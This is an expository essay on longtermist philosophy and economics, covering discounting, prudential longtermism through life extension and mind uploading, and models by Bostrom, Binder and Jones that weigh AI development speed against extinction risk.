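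The Malthusian model supports the longtermist argument best, because it is the only one in which the population reliably recovers. But even there, permanently increasing the supply of natural resources would permanently increase the population, so preventing extinction isn't the only way to have a lasting effect. Most economists think the model describes modern families badly, since birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen.

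Newberry's large population estimates multiply the length of the future by the number of people the environment can support, so they assume that people will have enough children to reach that limit. This is close to assuming the Malthusian model. A longtermist who rejects that model can't infer how many people will live from the number the environment can support.

The long-term value ratio also depends heavily on whether governments spend sensibly on every danger. If they spend less on AI risk than even the interests of present people would justify, extra money may reduce the risk so cheaply that AI safety is still the best choice.

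### Pure time preference and discounting for extinction

So far we have counted each distant life as much as a present one, if someone gets to live it. Pure time preference would change this, even at a very low rate. Riedener calculates in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that if each year's benefits count 99.99% as much as the previous year's, our interests matter more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as much as those of people in a million years. At that rate, a hundred trillion people spread evenly over those million years would count as much as about a trillion people today. At 1% a year, they would count as much as only about ten billion, not many more than are alive now.

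Riedener asks us to imagine that the whole universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years, without anyone noticing. If your partner's birthday is tomorrow, it is now a thousand years away, but you have just as much reason to buy a present. The delay in itself therefore doesn't seem to matter. Some people may have other reasons to discount their own later years, but those reasons wouldn't justify giving less weight to another person's pain because she will be born later.

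A better argument for discounting appeals to relationships. Most people think it is permissible to care more about their grandchildren than about more distant descendants, and Mogensen has suggested that a whole generation might likewise owe more to the next one than to later ones. Riedener replies that this can't reduce our concern far enough, because we have no significant relationship with most people alive today and still ought to care a good deal about them. If distant people count as much as living strangers, a quadrillion of them would still outweigh almost everything else. Arguments from gratitude, friendship and the duty to compensate people we have harmed face the same problem, because these give us reasons to do more for some people without lowering what we owe to strangers.

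Discounting for extinction risk avoids this dispute because it counts distant people's well-being for less only because they may never exist. A constant risk of 20% per century has the same effect as a discount rate of about 0.2% a year. At that risk, humanity would have about an 11% chance of lasting another thousand years and roughly a 0.1% chance of lasting three thousand. Thorstad suggests that opponents of longtermism could use this discount in place of pure time preference.

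The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the risk is high enough that we should mainly consider people in the next few thousand years. Barrett and Schmidt call this "medium longtermism", which still gives us reason to build institutions that will serve people well for centuries. They think a "full" longtermism, which looks millions of years ahead, arguably has to assume a time of perils if it rests on preventing extinction.

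Discounting for extinction is clearly right if we have estimated the risk correctly and don't count it twice. The expected hundred trillion future lives already allow for a 99.9% chance that humanity won't survive for a billion years. Unlike pure time preference, this discount depends on what we do, because making humanity safer makes distant lives more likely.

### Authenticity and meaning

Riedener defends a different reason to care less about people in the distant future than even about living strangers. He assumes that a good life contains various things, such as friendship and achievement, whose value to us doesn't depend entirely on whether we enjoy or want them. He also assumes that people in a million years will live in ways we can't imagine. They might enjoy art made of moving magnetic fields, or merge with each other as the closest kind of friendship.

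Riedener gives the example of Leah, who teaches Zen but finds meditation tedious and doesn't really believe what she teaches. Her life seems inauthentic because she has organised it around something whose value she doesn't appreciate. Riedener thinks that working for the distant future has the same fault, because we can only want distant people's lives to go well, without knowing what that would involve. When we help people alive today, by contrast, we understand the friendships and projects that make their lives good.

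His second argument is about meaning. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the child, Imani, with great care. Imani's happy life seems to add much more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, even if he could have predicted how happy she would be. Riedener thinks this is because Imani's interests and friendships reflect Djamila's character but are largely accidental from Egan's side. If AI safety work today leads to a wonderful life in a million years, the details of that life will be even more accidental for the people who did the work.

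Riedener argues that worrying about authenticity need not be self-indulgent, even when so many lives are at stake. In Riedener's example, Kaya is an Eritrean politician who could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating her salary to improve conditions on Chinese factory farms. She stays in Eritrea because she cares about the girls in its schools, and it would be odd to call that selfish.

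But trillions of lives are far more than slightly more good. Even if we counted each distant person a hundred thousand times less, enough of them would still outweigh the people alive now. Riedener therefore doesn't propose a discount rate. He thinks present people should sometimes come first however many distant people there are, because a life spent entirely on the distant future would cut us off from nearly everything we can value. He accepts that we should do much more for the distant future than we do now. In his view, the United States should spend more on AI safety and also help Ukraine for the sake of the Ukrainians.

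The argument works best against the claim that individuals must always do whatever is best for the far future. It is less clear why the argument should limit a government, which has no life of its own to make inauthentic or meaningless. The argument also has less force when the aim is to prevent suffering. We may have no idea what people in a million years will enjoy, but we already understand why agony would be bad for them or their digital successors, if they can feel it.

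## If people alive today could live for thousands of years

Someone who cares far more about people she knows than about strangers in the distant future would still have a reason to be a longtermist if she or some of the people she knows might be alive then. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that Prudential Longtermism is true of some people alive today, meaning that our acts influence those people's expected well-being mainly through effects in the far future. They argue that a small chance of extending life can be enough, and don't claim that any method is likely to work.

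They distinguish a weak version, on which most of the influence lies in the far future, from a strong version, on which the far future matters so much more that we can often ignore the near future. They compare the two periods by counting years of life, and they start the far future 100 years from now. A technology supports the weak version for a person if it gives her more expected years of life after that date than before it. It supports the strong version if it gives her at least 10,000 times as many, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

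Counting the years a person could live makes sense only if later years are about as good as earlier ones and our actions affect whether the person gets them. The second condition is easy to meet, because anything that kills someone now also removes their chance of a very long life.

### Stopping ageing

In 2019, 0.13% of Americans aged 30 to 31 died. If a treatment kept a person's yearly chance of death at that level indefinitely, her life expectancy would be 1/0.0013, or about 770 years. She would have a 27% chance of living another 1,000 years, but only about two chances in a million of living another 10,000.

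With the treatment, she can expect to live about 94 of the next 100 years and about 675 years after that. Without it, a 30-year-old American can expect about 50 more years, all of them in the near future. If q is the chance that she gets a treatment that works, the weak version holds for her when

675q > 94q + 50(1 − q)

The left side is the number of years she can expect in the far future, and the right side is the number she can expect in the near future. The inequality holds whenever q is above about 8%. If q is 10%, she can expect about 68 years in the far future and 54 in the near future. If q is 5%, she can expect about 34 and 52.

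It is hard to know whether 8% is too optimistic. Gustafsson and Kosonen think animal research has made significant progress and may soon lead to human trials. They also cite a warning from Eileen Crimmins, who studies ageing, that treatment may have to start at a very young age, which would be too late for people who are already adults.

Their calculation also leaves out wars and global catastrophes. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century equals about 0.18% a year, more than the 0.13% from everything else. If that risk never fell and every such catastrophe killed her, her life expectancy would be about 320 years, and q would have to be about 25% instead of 8%. So anyone who hopes to live for centuries has a selfish reason to want humanity to survive.

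Anti-ageing treatment cannot support the strong version at this death rate. Even if the treatment were certain to work, she would have only about seven times as many years in the far future as in the near future. To have 10,000 times as many, she would need a life expectancy of about a million years, which means a yearly chance of death of at most one in a million. If the treatment had only a 10% chance of working, her yearly chance of death after successful treatment would have to be about one in 5.5 million. Extinction would kill her too, so humanity's extinction risk would have to fall below 0.01% per century. The risk has to be about that low for the time of perils reply to restore an astronomically valuable future.

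### Freezing the brain until medicine improves

Cryonics stores a person's brain or whole body at a very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later medicine can repair and revive it. Vitrification hardens the water in the brain like glass, without forming the ice crystals that would damage cells. Organisations report having preserved several hundred people, but nobody has yet revived any of them, as Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie acknowledge in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026).

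There is some evidence that memories can survive a complete pause in brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* describes operations in which surgeons cool a patient until electrical activity in the brain temporarily stops, with little effect on long-term memory or personality. Short-term memories are less likely to survive. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes experiments in which nematode worms that had learned a behaviour before being frozen still showed it after revival. But these worms have about 300 neurons each, compared with about 86 billion in a person, and nobody has independently replicated the result.

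Expert opinion is divided. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, whose median estimate was a 41% chance that a successfully preserved brain would contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Their answers clustered around 75% and 10%, so few of them may hold the median view. In the later survey, of 334 American doctors, the median estimate was a 25.5% chance that enough information about memory and personality would survive for revival to be possible one day. The researchers' affiliations include a foundation that promotes such preservation, and fewer than one in ten of the neuroscientists they invited took part.

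Both questions assumed excellent preservation, but the procedure now begins only after a declaration of death, and the delay can do a lot of damage. A patient also needs someone to keep her cold, possibly for centuries, and someone willing and able to revive her. Suppose the information has a 25.5% chance of surviving under ideal conditions, and there is a 50% chance each that conditions are good enough, that storage lasts and that revival becomes possible. Her overall chance is then about 3%. If revival would come more than a century from now and give her 770 more years, she would need about a 6.5% chance of it for the expected gain to equal the 50 years she expects to live anyway. The 50% chances are invented, but they show how easily cryonics could fall short of the weak version.

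Cryonics can't reach the strong version either. A revived brain could still be destroyed in an accident, and the yearly risk while it wasn't frozen would again have to be below one in a million. Gustafsson and Kosonen think the main value of cryonics and anti-ageing treatments may be that they preserve people until something better arrives.

### Uploading a mind

Their best candidate is uploading, or whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a person's brain and running a model of it on a computer. A person who existed as software could have copies on Earth and Mars, so a disaster on one planet would not end her life.

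An emulation has to reproduce the processes inside the brain, not only its outputs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if you asked about a childhood event she never wrote down, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory itself, or could tell you that it had none.

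Scientists are a long way from emulating a human. They have mapped every neuron and connection in the brains of adult fruit flies. But no one has recorded the individual electrical spikes of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and working out what a neuron does from its structure alone is an unsolved problem. Mapping a brain at this level of detail also destroys it, since researchers have to preserve it with chemicals and usually cut it into very thin slices.

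The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a median date of about 2125 for the first human emulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is more optimistic. Its author thinks some of his readers will live to see one. He once found the idea absurd, partly because a 2023 estimate put the cost of mapping a mouse brain at more than $7 billion. After a year of research, he thinks a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million. If 2125 is right, most people now alive will need another technology to live that long. Someone with a constant 0.13% yearly risk of death would have an 88% chance of surviving a century.

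### What matters in survival

Whether uploading would be good for you depends on what makes a future life worth caring about as your own. Philosophers give several answers.

- **Psychological continuity.** There must be an overlapping chain of memories and other mental connections between you now and the later person. You remember last year, last year you remembered the year before, and so on. An upload could satisfy this, if it doesn't matter that the connections run through a scanner.
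- **Physical continuity.** The later person must have your brain, or enough of it. An upload would not. A revived cryonics patient would, even if she had lost all her memories, which on the psychological view would be as bad as death.
- **Phenomenal continuity.** Your present stream of consciousness must flow into the later person's experiences. A sudden scan might break the stream, but the philosopher Barry Dainton suggests that replacing the brain bit by bit with equivalent silicon parts would preserve it.

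Gustafsson and Kosonen find some kind of mental continuity most plausible. They think brains and bodies seem important because until now we have needed them to keep a mind going.

They set aside whether the upload would be identical to you. Two uploads can't both be you, since they are distinct from each other. But in one case, surgeons divide Anna's brain between two bodies, and this suggests that a second survivor needn't take away anything that matters.

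### How quickly a long simulation fades in value

In the example based on McMahan's account, ties that weakened by 2% a year made a thousand extra years worth only about 50. Gustafsson and Kosonen show that uploads can face the same problem even if a chain of overlapping connections is enough, because the strength of a chain, they propose, is the product of its links. If each year-long stage of the upload retains 98% of the psychology of the stage before, and every year is equally good, even a simulation that ran forever would be worth only

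0.98 + 0.98<sup>2</sup> + 0.98<sup>3</sup> + … = 0.98/(1 − 0.98) = 49

years of life with full ties. The next table divides this total between the near and the far future for several retention rates.

| Psychology retained each year | Value of the first 100 years | Value of all later years |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 42.5 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 63 | 36 |
| 99.9% | 95 | 904 |
| 99.9999% | 100 | About 1 million |

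The later years are worth more than the first hundred if the upload retains over 99.3% a year, but they are worth 10,000 times as much only if it retains about 99.9999%.

The upload would have little reason to change so slowly. Each stage wants the next one to remember it, because that strengthens its own stake in the future. But a stage has no such reason to preserve memories of your life, which is in its past. Because storage is limited, it will probably drop some old memories eventually to make room for more useful ones.

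Rising well-being could offset the fading. At 98% retention, each year would be worth more to you than the one before if life got more than about 2% better every year. But life would have to keep improving at that rate for a very long time. At 2% a year, it would be over seven times as good after a century and nearly 400 million times as good after a thousand years.

### Copies of one person

Once a computer can run one simulation of a person, it can run many. Gustafsson and Kosonen ask which of the following outcomes would be best for someone about to be uploaded. The numbers in the middle columns are years of very good life, and a dash means nobody runs the second copy.

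| Outcome | First copy | Second copy | Added over copies | Averaged over copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| A+ | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

B is better for her than A if we add up the value of the copies' lives, but worse if we treat B as an even chance of being one copy or the other, because she then gets three years for certain.

Gustafsson and Kosonen defend adding with an argument that resembles the one Parfit used to reach the Repugnant Conclusion. A+ has everything that was good for her in A, plus a second copy of her who lives one good year. The extra copy shouldn't make A+ worse for her than A. In B, the first copy lives one year less than in A+ and the second lives two years more. This seems to be an improvement, because she is related to both copies in the same way. So B is better for her than A.

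Averaging also has the strange implication that creating one copy with a miserable life can be better for a person than creating two copies with lives worth living. Suppose one copy will have a life worth 13. Adding two more with lives worth 1 each lowers the average to 5, while adding one with a life worth −1 lowers it only to 6.

But adding up the value of your copies' lives leads to a personal version of the Repugnant Conclusion. For any number of copies with wonderful lives, some much larger number with lives barely worth living would be better for you. Many people would be at least as unwilling to accept this about their own future as about the world's population, and for them it counts against the first or second step of the argument.

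If adding is right, the total value to you of your copies' lives can keep growing, because the number of copies can increase faster than your tie to each one fades. Suppose every copy duplicates itself once a decade and keeps 98% of its psychology each year. After 100 years there are 1,024 copies, each with a tie to you of about 0.13, so a year of their combined lives is worth about 136 years of yours. After 300 years there are about a billion copies, and a year of their combined lives is worth about 2.5 million years of yours. Even if copying then stopped, the rest of their lives would be worth over 120 million years of yours. A 0.5% chance of this happening to you would be enough for the strong version.

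If everyone now alive did the same, there would be about eight billion billion minds. Newberry's scenario for digital minds on Earth has only 10<sup>14</sup> lives in a century, so the copies would need to spread well beyond the planet or compete for the available computers. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that the copies could avoid competing by merging and dividing at regular intervals, as beings in one of Parfit's examples do every autumn and spring. Each copy would then be connected to nearly all later ones, and their interests would mostly coincide. This would reduce conflict without adding computing power.

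### From one person's future to everyone's

Prudential Longtermism is a claim about what is good for a particular person. It becomes a moral argument only when combined with a view about whose good we should promote. If we should minimise the strongest complaint that anyone could have, it may be enough that one person stands to lose a vast future. Common-sense morality gives special weight to family and friends, so it matters whether the claim is true of enough of them. A person-affecting utilitarian, who adds up benefits to existing people, needs the claim to be true of enough of those people.

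Like ordinary longtermists, people alive today would have reason to prevent extinction, because it would end their own long lives. But they are ageing, so they also have reason to want life extension soon. Gustafsson and Kosonen would therefore prioritise life-extension research and accept more existential risk from AI than ordinary longtermists do.

For example, suppose slow AI development has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of stopping ageing in time for a 30-year-old, while fast development has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 30% chance of stopping ageing in time. If she otherwise lives another 50 years, her life expectancy is about 120 years under slow development and about 260 under fast, so she should prefer fast development. On the total view, with a hundred trillion people expected to follow, the extra five percentage points of risk mean an expected loss of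 five trillion lives. That loss is hundreds of times larger than the total gain in life expectancy for everyone now alive.

If slow AI development would also stop ageing in time for someone alive today, she should prefer it to fast development because it is safer. The argument for speed is therefore weaker if a modest medical advance could keep her alive during a delay, or if good preservation after death could allow her to be revived later.

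### Others who will exist whatever we do

A view that counts only people who will exist whatever we do may have to count many more beings than those now living on Earth. If two uploads of a living person both count as continuations of her, the number of beings whose interests matter can grow enormously without anyone creating a new person. But some philosophers think a person who splits in this way dies, in which case the uploads would be new people and the view would not count them.

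Distant aliens are another possibility. Nothing we do can affect them until a signal or other physical effect from Earth reaches them, and none can travel faster than light. Any aliens alive when the first effect arrives would therefore have existed whatever we did. After that, even small disturbances will change which aliens come into existence, just as our acts change who is born here. But if the aliens alive at that point live for centuries, ships or messages from Earth would have time to help or harm them. Over billions of years, our influence could reach an enormous number of such beings.

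On this argument, our descendants matter mainly because of what they could do for others. Someone with a person-affecting view could therefore care a great deal about human survival even if nobody now alive gets a longer life. But the argument requires that aliens exist, that many of them live long enough for our descendants to reach them, and that our descendants would do them more good than harm. We have much less evidence about any of this than about human ageing, and a civilisation spreading from Earth could be a disaster for the aliens it met.

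### Whether planning a century at a time is enough

A practical objection is that none of this should change what anyone does now. You will find out within a normal lifespan whether you are going to live much longer, and if you are, you can start planning for the year 3000 when you are 100. Starting now would gain you little, and if life-extending technology never arrives, you will have wasted part of your life on those plans.

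The objection also applies to humanity. Parents try to leave a good world to their children, who will try to do the same for theirs. Under this "rolling longtermism", each generation plans about a century ahead, as people have always done, and the horizon moves forward with each generation. On this view, even donating to ageing research is ordinary prudence, because it is meant to help you survive the next few decades.

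You can sensibly put off most long-term plans, such as what career to have at age 500, but only if you stay alive, and some choices can't be undone. If you die a year before a treatment becomes available, or an AI catastrophe kills everyone, you can't revise your plans later. In the example with a 10% chance of anti-ageing, a fatal accident today takes away about 54 expected years of life in the next 100 years and 68 after that. Most of the value of avoiding the accident therefore lies more than 100 years from now, even though you have to avoid it today.

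We can decide whether you should eat today by comparing what would probably happen if you did with what would happen if you didn't, taking later meals into account. A month of food keeps you alive for a month, but without it you would lose decades. A supporter of the objection might deny that you can credit today's act with all those years, since you will also have to eat and avoid accidents in every one of them. But we don't need to divide the credit among those acts to make the choice.

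So Prudential Longtermism mostly strengthens the case for familiar precautions. Its distinctive advice is about trade-offs, such as how much danger to accept for faster medical progress.

### Whether an upload would be conscious, and whether it would be you

If well-being consists in good and bad experiences, uploads without experiences would add nothing to Gustafsson and Kosonen's argument, however many copies there were. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that 66 respondents to an expert survey gave a median probability of 90% that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. That is encouraging, but a particular emulation might still not be conscious. The brain emulation report by Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly excludes the questions of consciousness and whether personality would be preserved.

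Asking the upload may not settle whether the original person survived. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, keep expressing enthusiasm. We would expect this whether or not the original person had survived in the sense she cared about, so it gives us little evidence either way.

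Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest a biological alternative for people who doubt that computers can be conscious. A machine could use the scan to build a new human body and brain with the same psychology, as a teletransporter does in fiction. For people who think survival requires a continuous stream of consciousness, they suggest dividing the brain, putting the halves in separate bodies and completing each half with a replica of the other. Neither method is possible today, and someone who thinks survival requires her original brain would still reject the first method.

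These doubts matter most to someone who would give up healthy years to be scanned. If she waits until she is about to die, she has little to lose. An early scan is not a good substitute, because if a scanner copied her at 40 and she lived to 80, the replica would continue her life as it was at 40 and know nothing of the next forty years. On Gustafsson and Kosonen's account, her relation to the replica at 80 would lack what matters in survival. If an upload did continue her life, she would have something to fear, because whoever controlled the computer would control her.

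### Reliance on small probabilities

The weak version doesn't depend on a tiny probability, since the calculation for anti-ageing requires a chance of about 8%. The strong version may depend on one, because several uncertain claims must all be true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that uploading arrives in time, and a 50% chance for each of three further claims: that uploads are conscious, that they preserve what matters, and that we should add up the value of all the copies. The combined chance is 1.25%, which is above the 0.5% needed in the example with a billion copies. But if there is only a one in a thousand chance that anyone would be allowed a billion copies, the combined chance falls to about one in 80,000. The strong version would then hold only if the number of copies might be much larger than a billion.

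Many people would refuse to organise their lives around a one in 80,000 chance, however good the outcome. Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that people who depart from maximising expected value can be open to a "money pump", a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave them worse off for certain. This is a serious drawback, though some people will accept it rather than give up a secure and happy life for a remote chance of a vast one.

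The even chance that we should add over copies has another problem. It is a probability about values, and Gustafsson and Kosonen admit that adding and averaging have no common unit. If we compare the numbers directly, adding will dominate the decision even for someone who is almost sure that averaging is right, because its numbers are billions of times larger. A person could reasonably doubt that a theory should have so much influence because its numbers are the largest.

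### The prudential doomsday argument

The last objection is that your present age is evidence against a very long life. Suppose you will live either 80 years or 800, and you are now under 80. If you treat this moment as a random sample from your life, the chance of finding yourself under 80 is 100% if your life is short and 10% if it is long. By Bayes' rule, if you gave the long life an 8% chance before considering your age, you should now give it less than 1%. To end up at 8%, you would have to start at about 46%. For a life of 80,000 years, the evidence against it would be a hundred times stronger.

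Bostrom replies that you should treat the present moment as a random sample from everyone's lives, not only your own. An 800-year life has ten times as many moments as an 80-year one, so a random moment is ten times as likely to come from it. But only a tenth of the moments in an 800-year life come before age 80, so the two effects cancel. If you know that 8% of people live for 800 years, you should therefore still give yourself an 8% chance of doing so when you find that you are under 80. The same reasoning explains why being ten is no reason for a child to doubt that she will reach 80.

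Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that this reply assumes we know how long people live on average, which is what we are trying to find out when we ask about radical life extension. They also consider a principle that favours hypotheses on which there are more moments of experience in total. This principle doesn't favour long lives as such, because a world with a few very long lives can contain just as many moments as one with many short lives.

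They leave the problem unsolved. It depends on whether we should treat the present moment as a random sample, which is controversial because nothing selected it at random. Someone who accepts this assumption should be much less confident of living for centuries, and so less willing to risk catastrophe for the sake of those years.

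## The cost of delay when future people count and when they do not

Someone who hopes to live for centuries has a reason to want AI developed sooner, because she may die before it produces the treatment she needs. On the total view, delay is also a loss for people who don't exist yet, since a civilisation that spreads through space later will contain fewer happy lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated how many fewer, but argued that this enormous number should make almost no difference to what we do.

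### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at 10<sup>13</sup>. If 10<sup>10</sup> people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at once. If each person lived for a century, delaying settlement by a century would prevent 10<sup>23</sup> lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives.

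Digital minds would make the number much larger. Bostrom cites estimates that computers built around one star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and that a human brain performs at most about 10<sup>17</sup>. All the stars together could then run

10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>

minds at once, and each second of delay would cost about 10<sup>29</sup> lives.

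This is a weaker argument for speed than it seems, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay we could realistically cause would last decades at most. Suppose a settled supercluster would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people for a billion years, or ten million centuries.

- The whole future contains 10<sup>23</sup> × 10<sup>7</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives.
- One percentage point less risk of losing it is worth 10<sup>28</sup> lives.
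- One year of delay costs 10<sup>21</sup> lives.

So one percentage point is worth 10<sup>28</sup>/10<sup>21</sup> years of delay, or ten million years. Counting digital minds doesn't change this, because it multiplies the second and third figures equally. Bostrom writes "over" ten million years, and either a longer future or worse odds of success would justify a longer delay. If humanity had only an even chance of settling the supercluster, the expected loss from a year's delay would be half as large, and one percentage point would be worth nearly 20 million years.

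Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should simply minimise existential risk. Later writers often use his phrase "astronomical waste" for what humanity would lose by never expanding, although he meant what it would lose by delaying expansion.

He thinks the argument also works for people who value friendship or noble character as well as happiness. They only need to reject pure time preference and agree that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are happy. He adds that discounting the future wouldn't change the conclusion if the rate were very low. One percentage point is worth about a hundred years of delay at a discount rate of 0.01% a year, but only one year at a rate of 1%.

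### Why existing people can't wait as long

Bostrom then considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If none of them will live to use the resources of space, they lose nothing when its settlement is delayed. If some of them might, the loss depends on how much they would gain from those resources. Bostrom argues that the gain could be large, because advanced technology could turn resources into things nobody can buy today, such as much greater mental powers and perhaps billions of years of experience. He sees no clear reason why the value of these should fall off sharply as people get more of them. This is his answer to the objection that galaxies full of resources would probably add little to a person's life, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money.

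The person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk that existing people die of old age before they can benefit against the risk that a catastrophe kills everybody. The 2003 paper does not quantify this trade-off, but Bostrom does in his 2026 models. Roughly 62 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, and a one-percentage-point reduction in the probability of catastrophe would prevent 80 million expected deaths. If a successful launch would prevent all of the yearly deaths, that reduction would justify a delay of up to about 15 months. If it would prevent only one in ten, the same reduction would justify up to about 13 years, so the case for speed depends on how strong the evidence is that superintelligence would keep people alive.

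### When waiting is also dangerous

The ten-million-year figure has a different weakness, which is that it assumes humanity can wait safely. If natural disasters alone carry a 0.01% risk of extinction per century, humanity would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving ten million years. Even a short delay leaves humanity exposed to dangers that a safe superintelligence might have removed.

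Damon Binder's 2021 model includes this danger. Humanity faces a background risk of extinction, λ, each year. At any time t it can launch a superintelligence, which is aligned with probability p(t). An aligned system ends all other risks and secures a great future, and a misaligned one kills everyone. If S(t) is the chance of surviving until t, then the chance of reaching the great future by launching at t is

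W(t) = S(t) × p(t)

Each year of waiting reduces S by a fraction λ and, if safety research succeeds, increases p. Waiting therefore helps as long as

p′/p > λ

where p′ is the yearly increase in p. In words, you should stop waiting when the proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the yearly background risk. If another year would raise that chance from 90% to 91%, a gain of about 1.1%, it is worth waiting unless the background risk is higher than that.

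Suppose the risk of a misaligned launch falls by about 10% a year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. Under the rule, humanity should launch when the launch risk reaches about 1%. If the launch risk starts at 20%, that takes about 30 years, and the overall chance of success is about 96%, compared with 80% for launching at once. But as long as the background risk never falls towards zero, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the system is, because waiting forever means certain extinction.

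The same reasoning gives the longest delay worth accepting for a given reduction in risk under each set of assumptions. If the launch is otherwise almost certain to succeed, the number of years worth waiting to cut the risk of failure by one percentage point is about 1% divided by the share of the future's value lost with each year of delay.

| Whose lives count, and what waiting costs | Share lost per year | Delay worth one percentage point |
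|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, with a billion safe years ahead | One billionth | 10 million years |
| Everyone's, with a background risk of 0.01% a century | One millionth | 10,000 years |
| Everyone's, with a background risk of 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 10 years |
| Everyone's, with pure time preference of 1% a year | 1% | 1 year |
| Existing people's, if success would end all deaths | 0.8% | 15 months |

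On the total view, an almost unlimited delay for AI safety is justified only if the world is otherwise safe in the meantime. Someone who cares about everyone who will ever live but puts the background risk at 1% a year should be about as impatient as someone who counts only the living.

Binder also points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it believes it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, then under the rule it should launch once the risk from launching falls to about 9%. Safety research can therefore backfire. A technique that cut the launch risk from 12% to 8% would lead that government to launch, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

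The model's weakest assumption is that safety improves steadily while we wait. If research stalls this year and the risk stays at 10%, a planner following the rule would launch now, even if a breakthrough next year would cut the risk to 1%. The planner would have to compare all possible launch dates, not just this year and next. The model also assumes that every successful launch is equally good, so it leaves out the people who die during the wait and the possibility that an aligned system serves a tyrant.

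### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk this would justify. In his first model, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Switching it off ends both the growth and the risk. Jones says he made up the risk figure and wants to show what the answer depends on rather than settle it.

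Typical American estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. Running the AI for another year therefore costs 1% of six, which is 6% of a year's consumption, and raises consumption by 10%. It is worth doing. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to what they consume. The planner should stop when

v = g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. With these numbers, that happens when v reaches ten.

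How soon it happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. (This is separate from the curvature of 0.26 that Bostrom applies to years of life.) If your consumption doubles, an extra pound is worth half as much to you when γ is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2, and an eighth as much when it is 3. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being has no upper limit, but it does have one when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, Jones's figures put the average American at 6 on a scale that stops at 7, so even infinite wealth would raise her well-being by only a sixth.

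| Curvature | Years to run the AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should never switch the AI on at any of these curvatures, because the value of a year of life is already 6 and g/δ is only 5.

People with different incomes would also accept different levels of risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept up to a 4% yearly risk in return for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%.

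### What changes when AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, a planner chooses once between launching the AI, with a one-off risk of killing everyone, and never launching it. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner should accept.

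| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than infinite wealth. A person already close to the ceiling gains little from more consumption but can still gain a lot from more years to enjoy what she has. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units" because both change how many years people live. In a 2025 presentation, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, he observes that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk matters.

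Leaving out consumption shows where the cut-offs come from. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, and a 1% death rate has the same effect as another 1% of discounting, so a stream of equally good years is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years. If AI halves mortality, the stream is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years and a 25% chance of nothing is worth 50 years, so the planner should accept at most a 25% risk for the longer lives alone. Higher consumption raises this limit by a few percentage points.

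Giving more weight to later generations has opposite effects depending on whether AI lengthens lives. Without longer lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because the planner would be risking an endless future for a limited gain. With longer lives, the acceptable risk exceeds 90% in Jones's 2023 calculation, partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the published version, separates how much people discount their own later years from how much the planner discounts later generations. There, the acceptable risk stays at about 25% even if the planner doesn't discount later generations at all.

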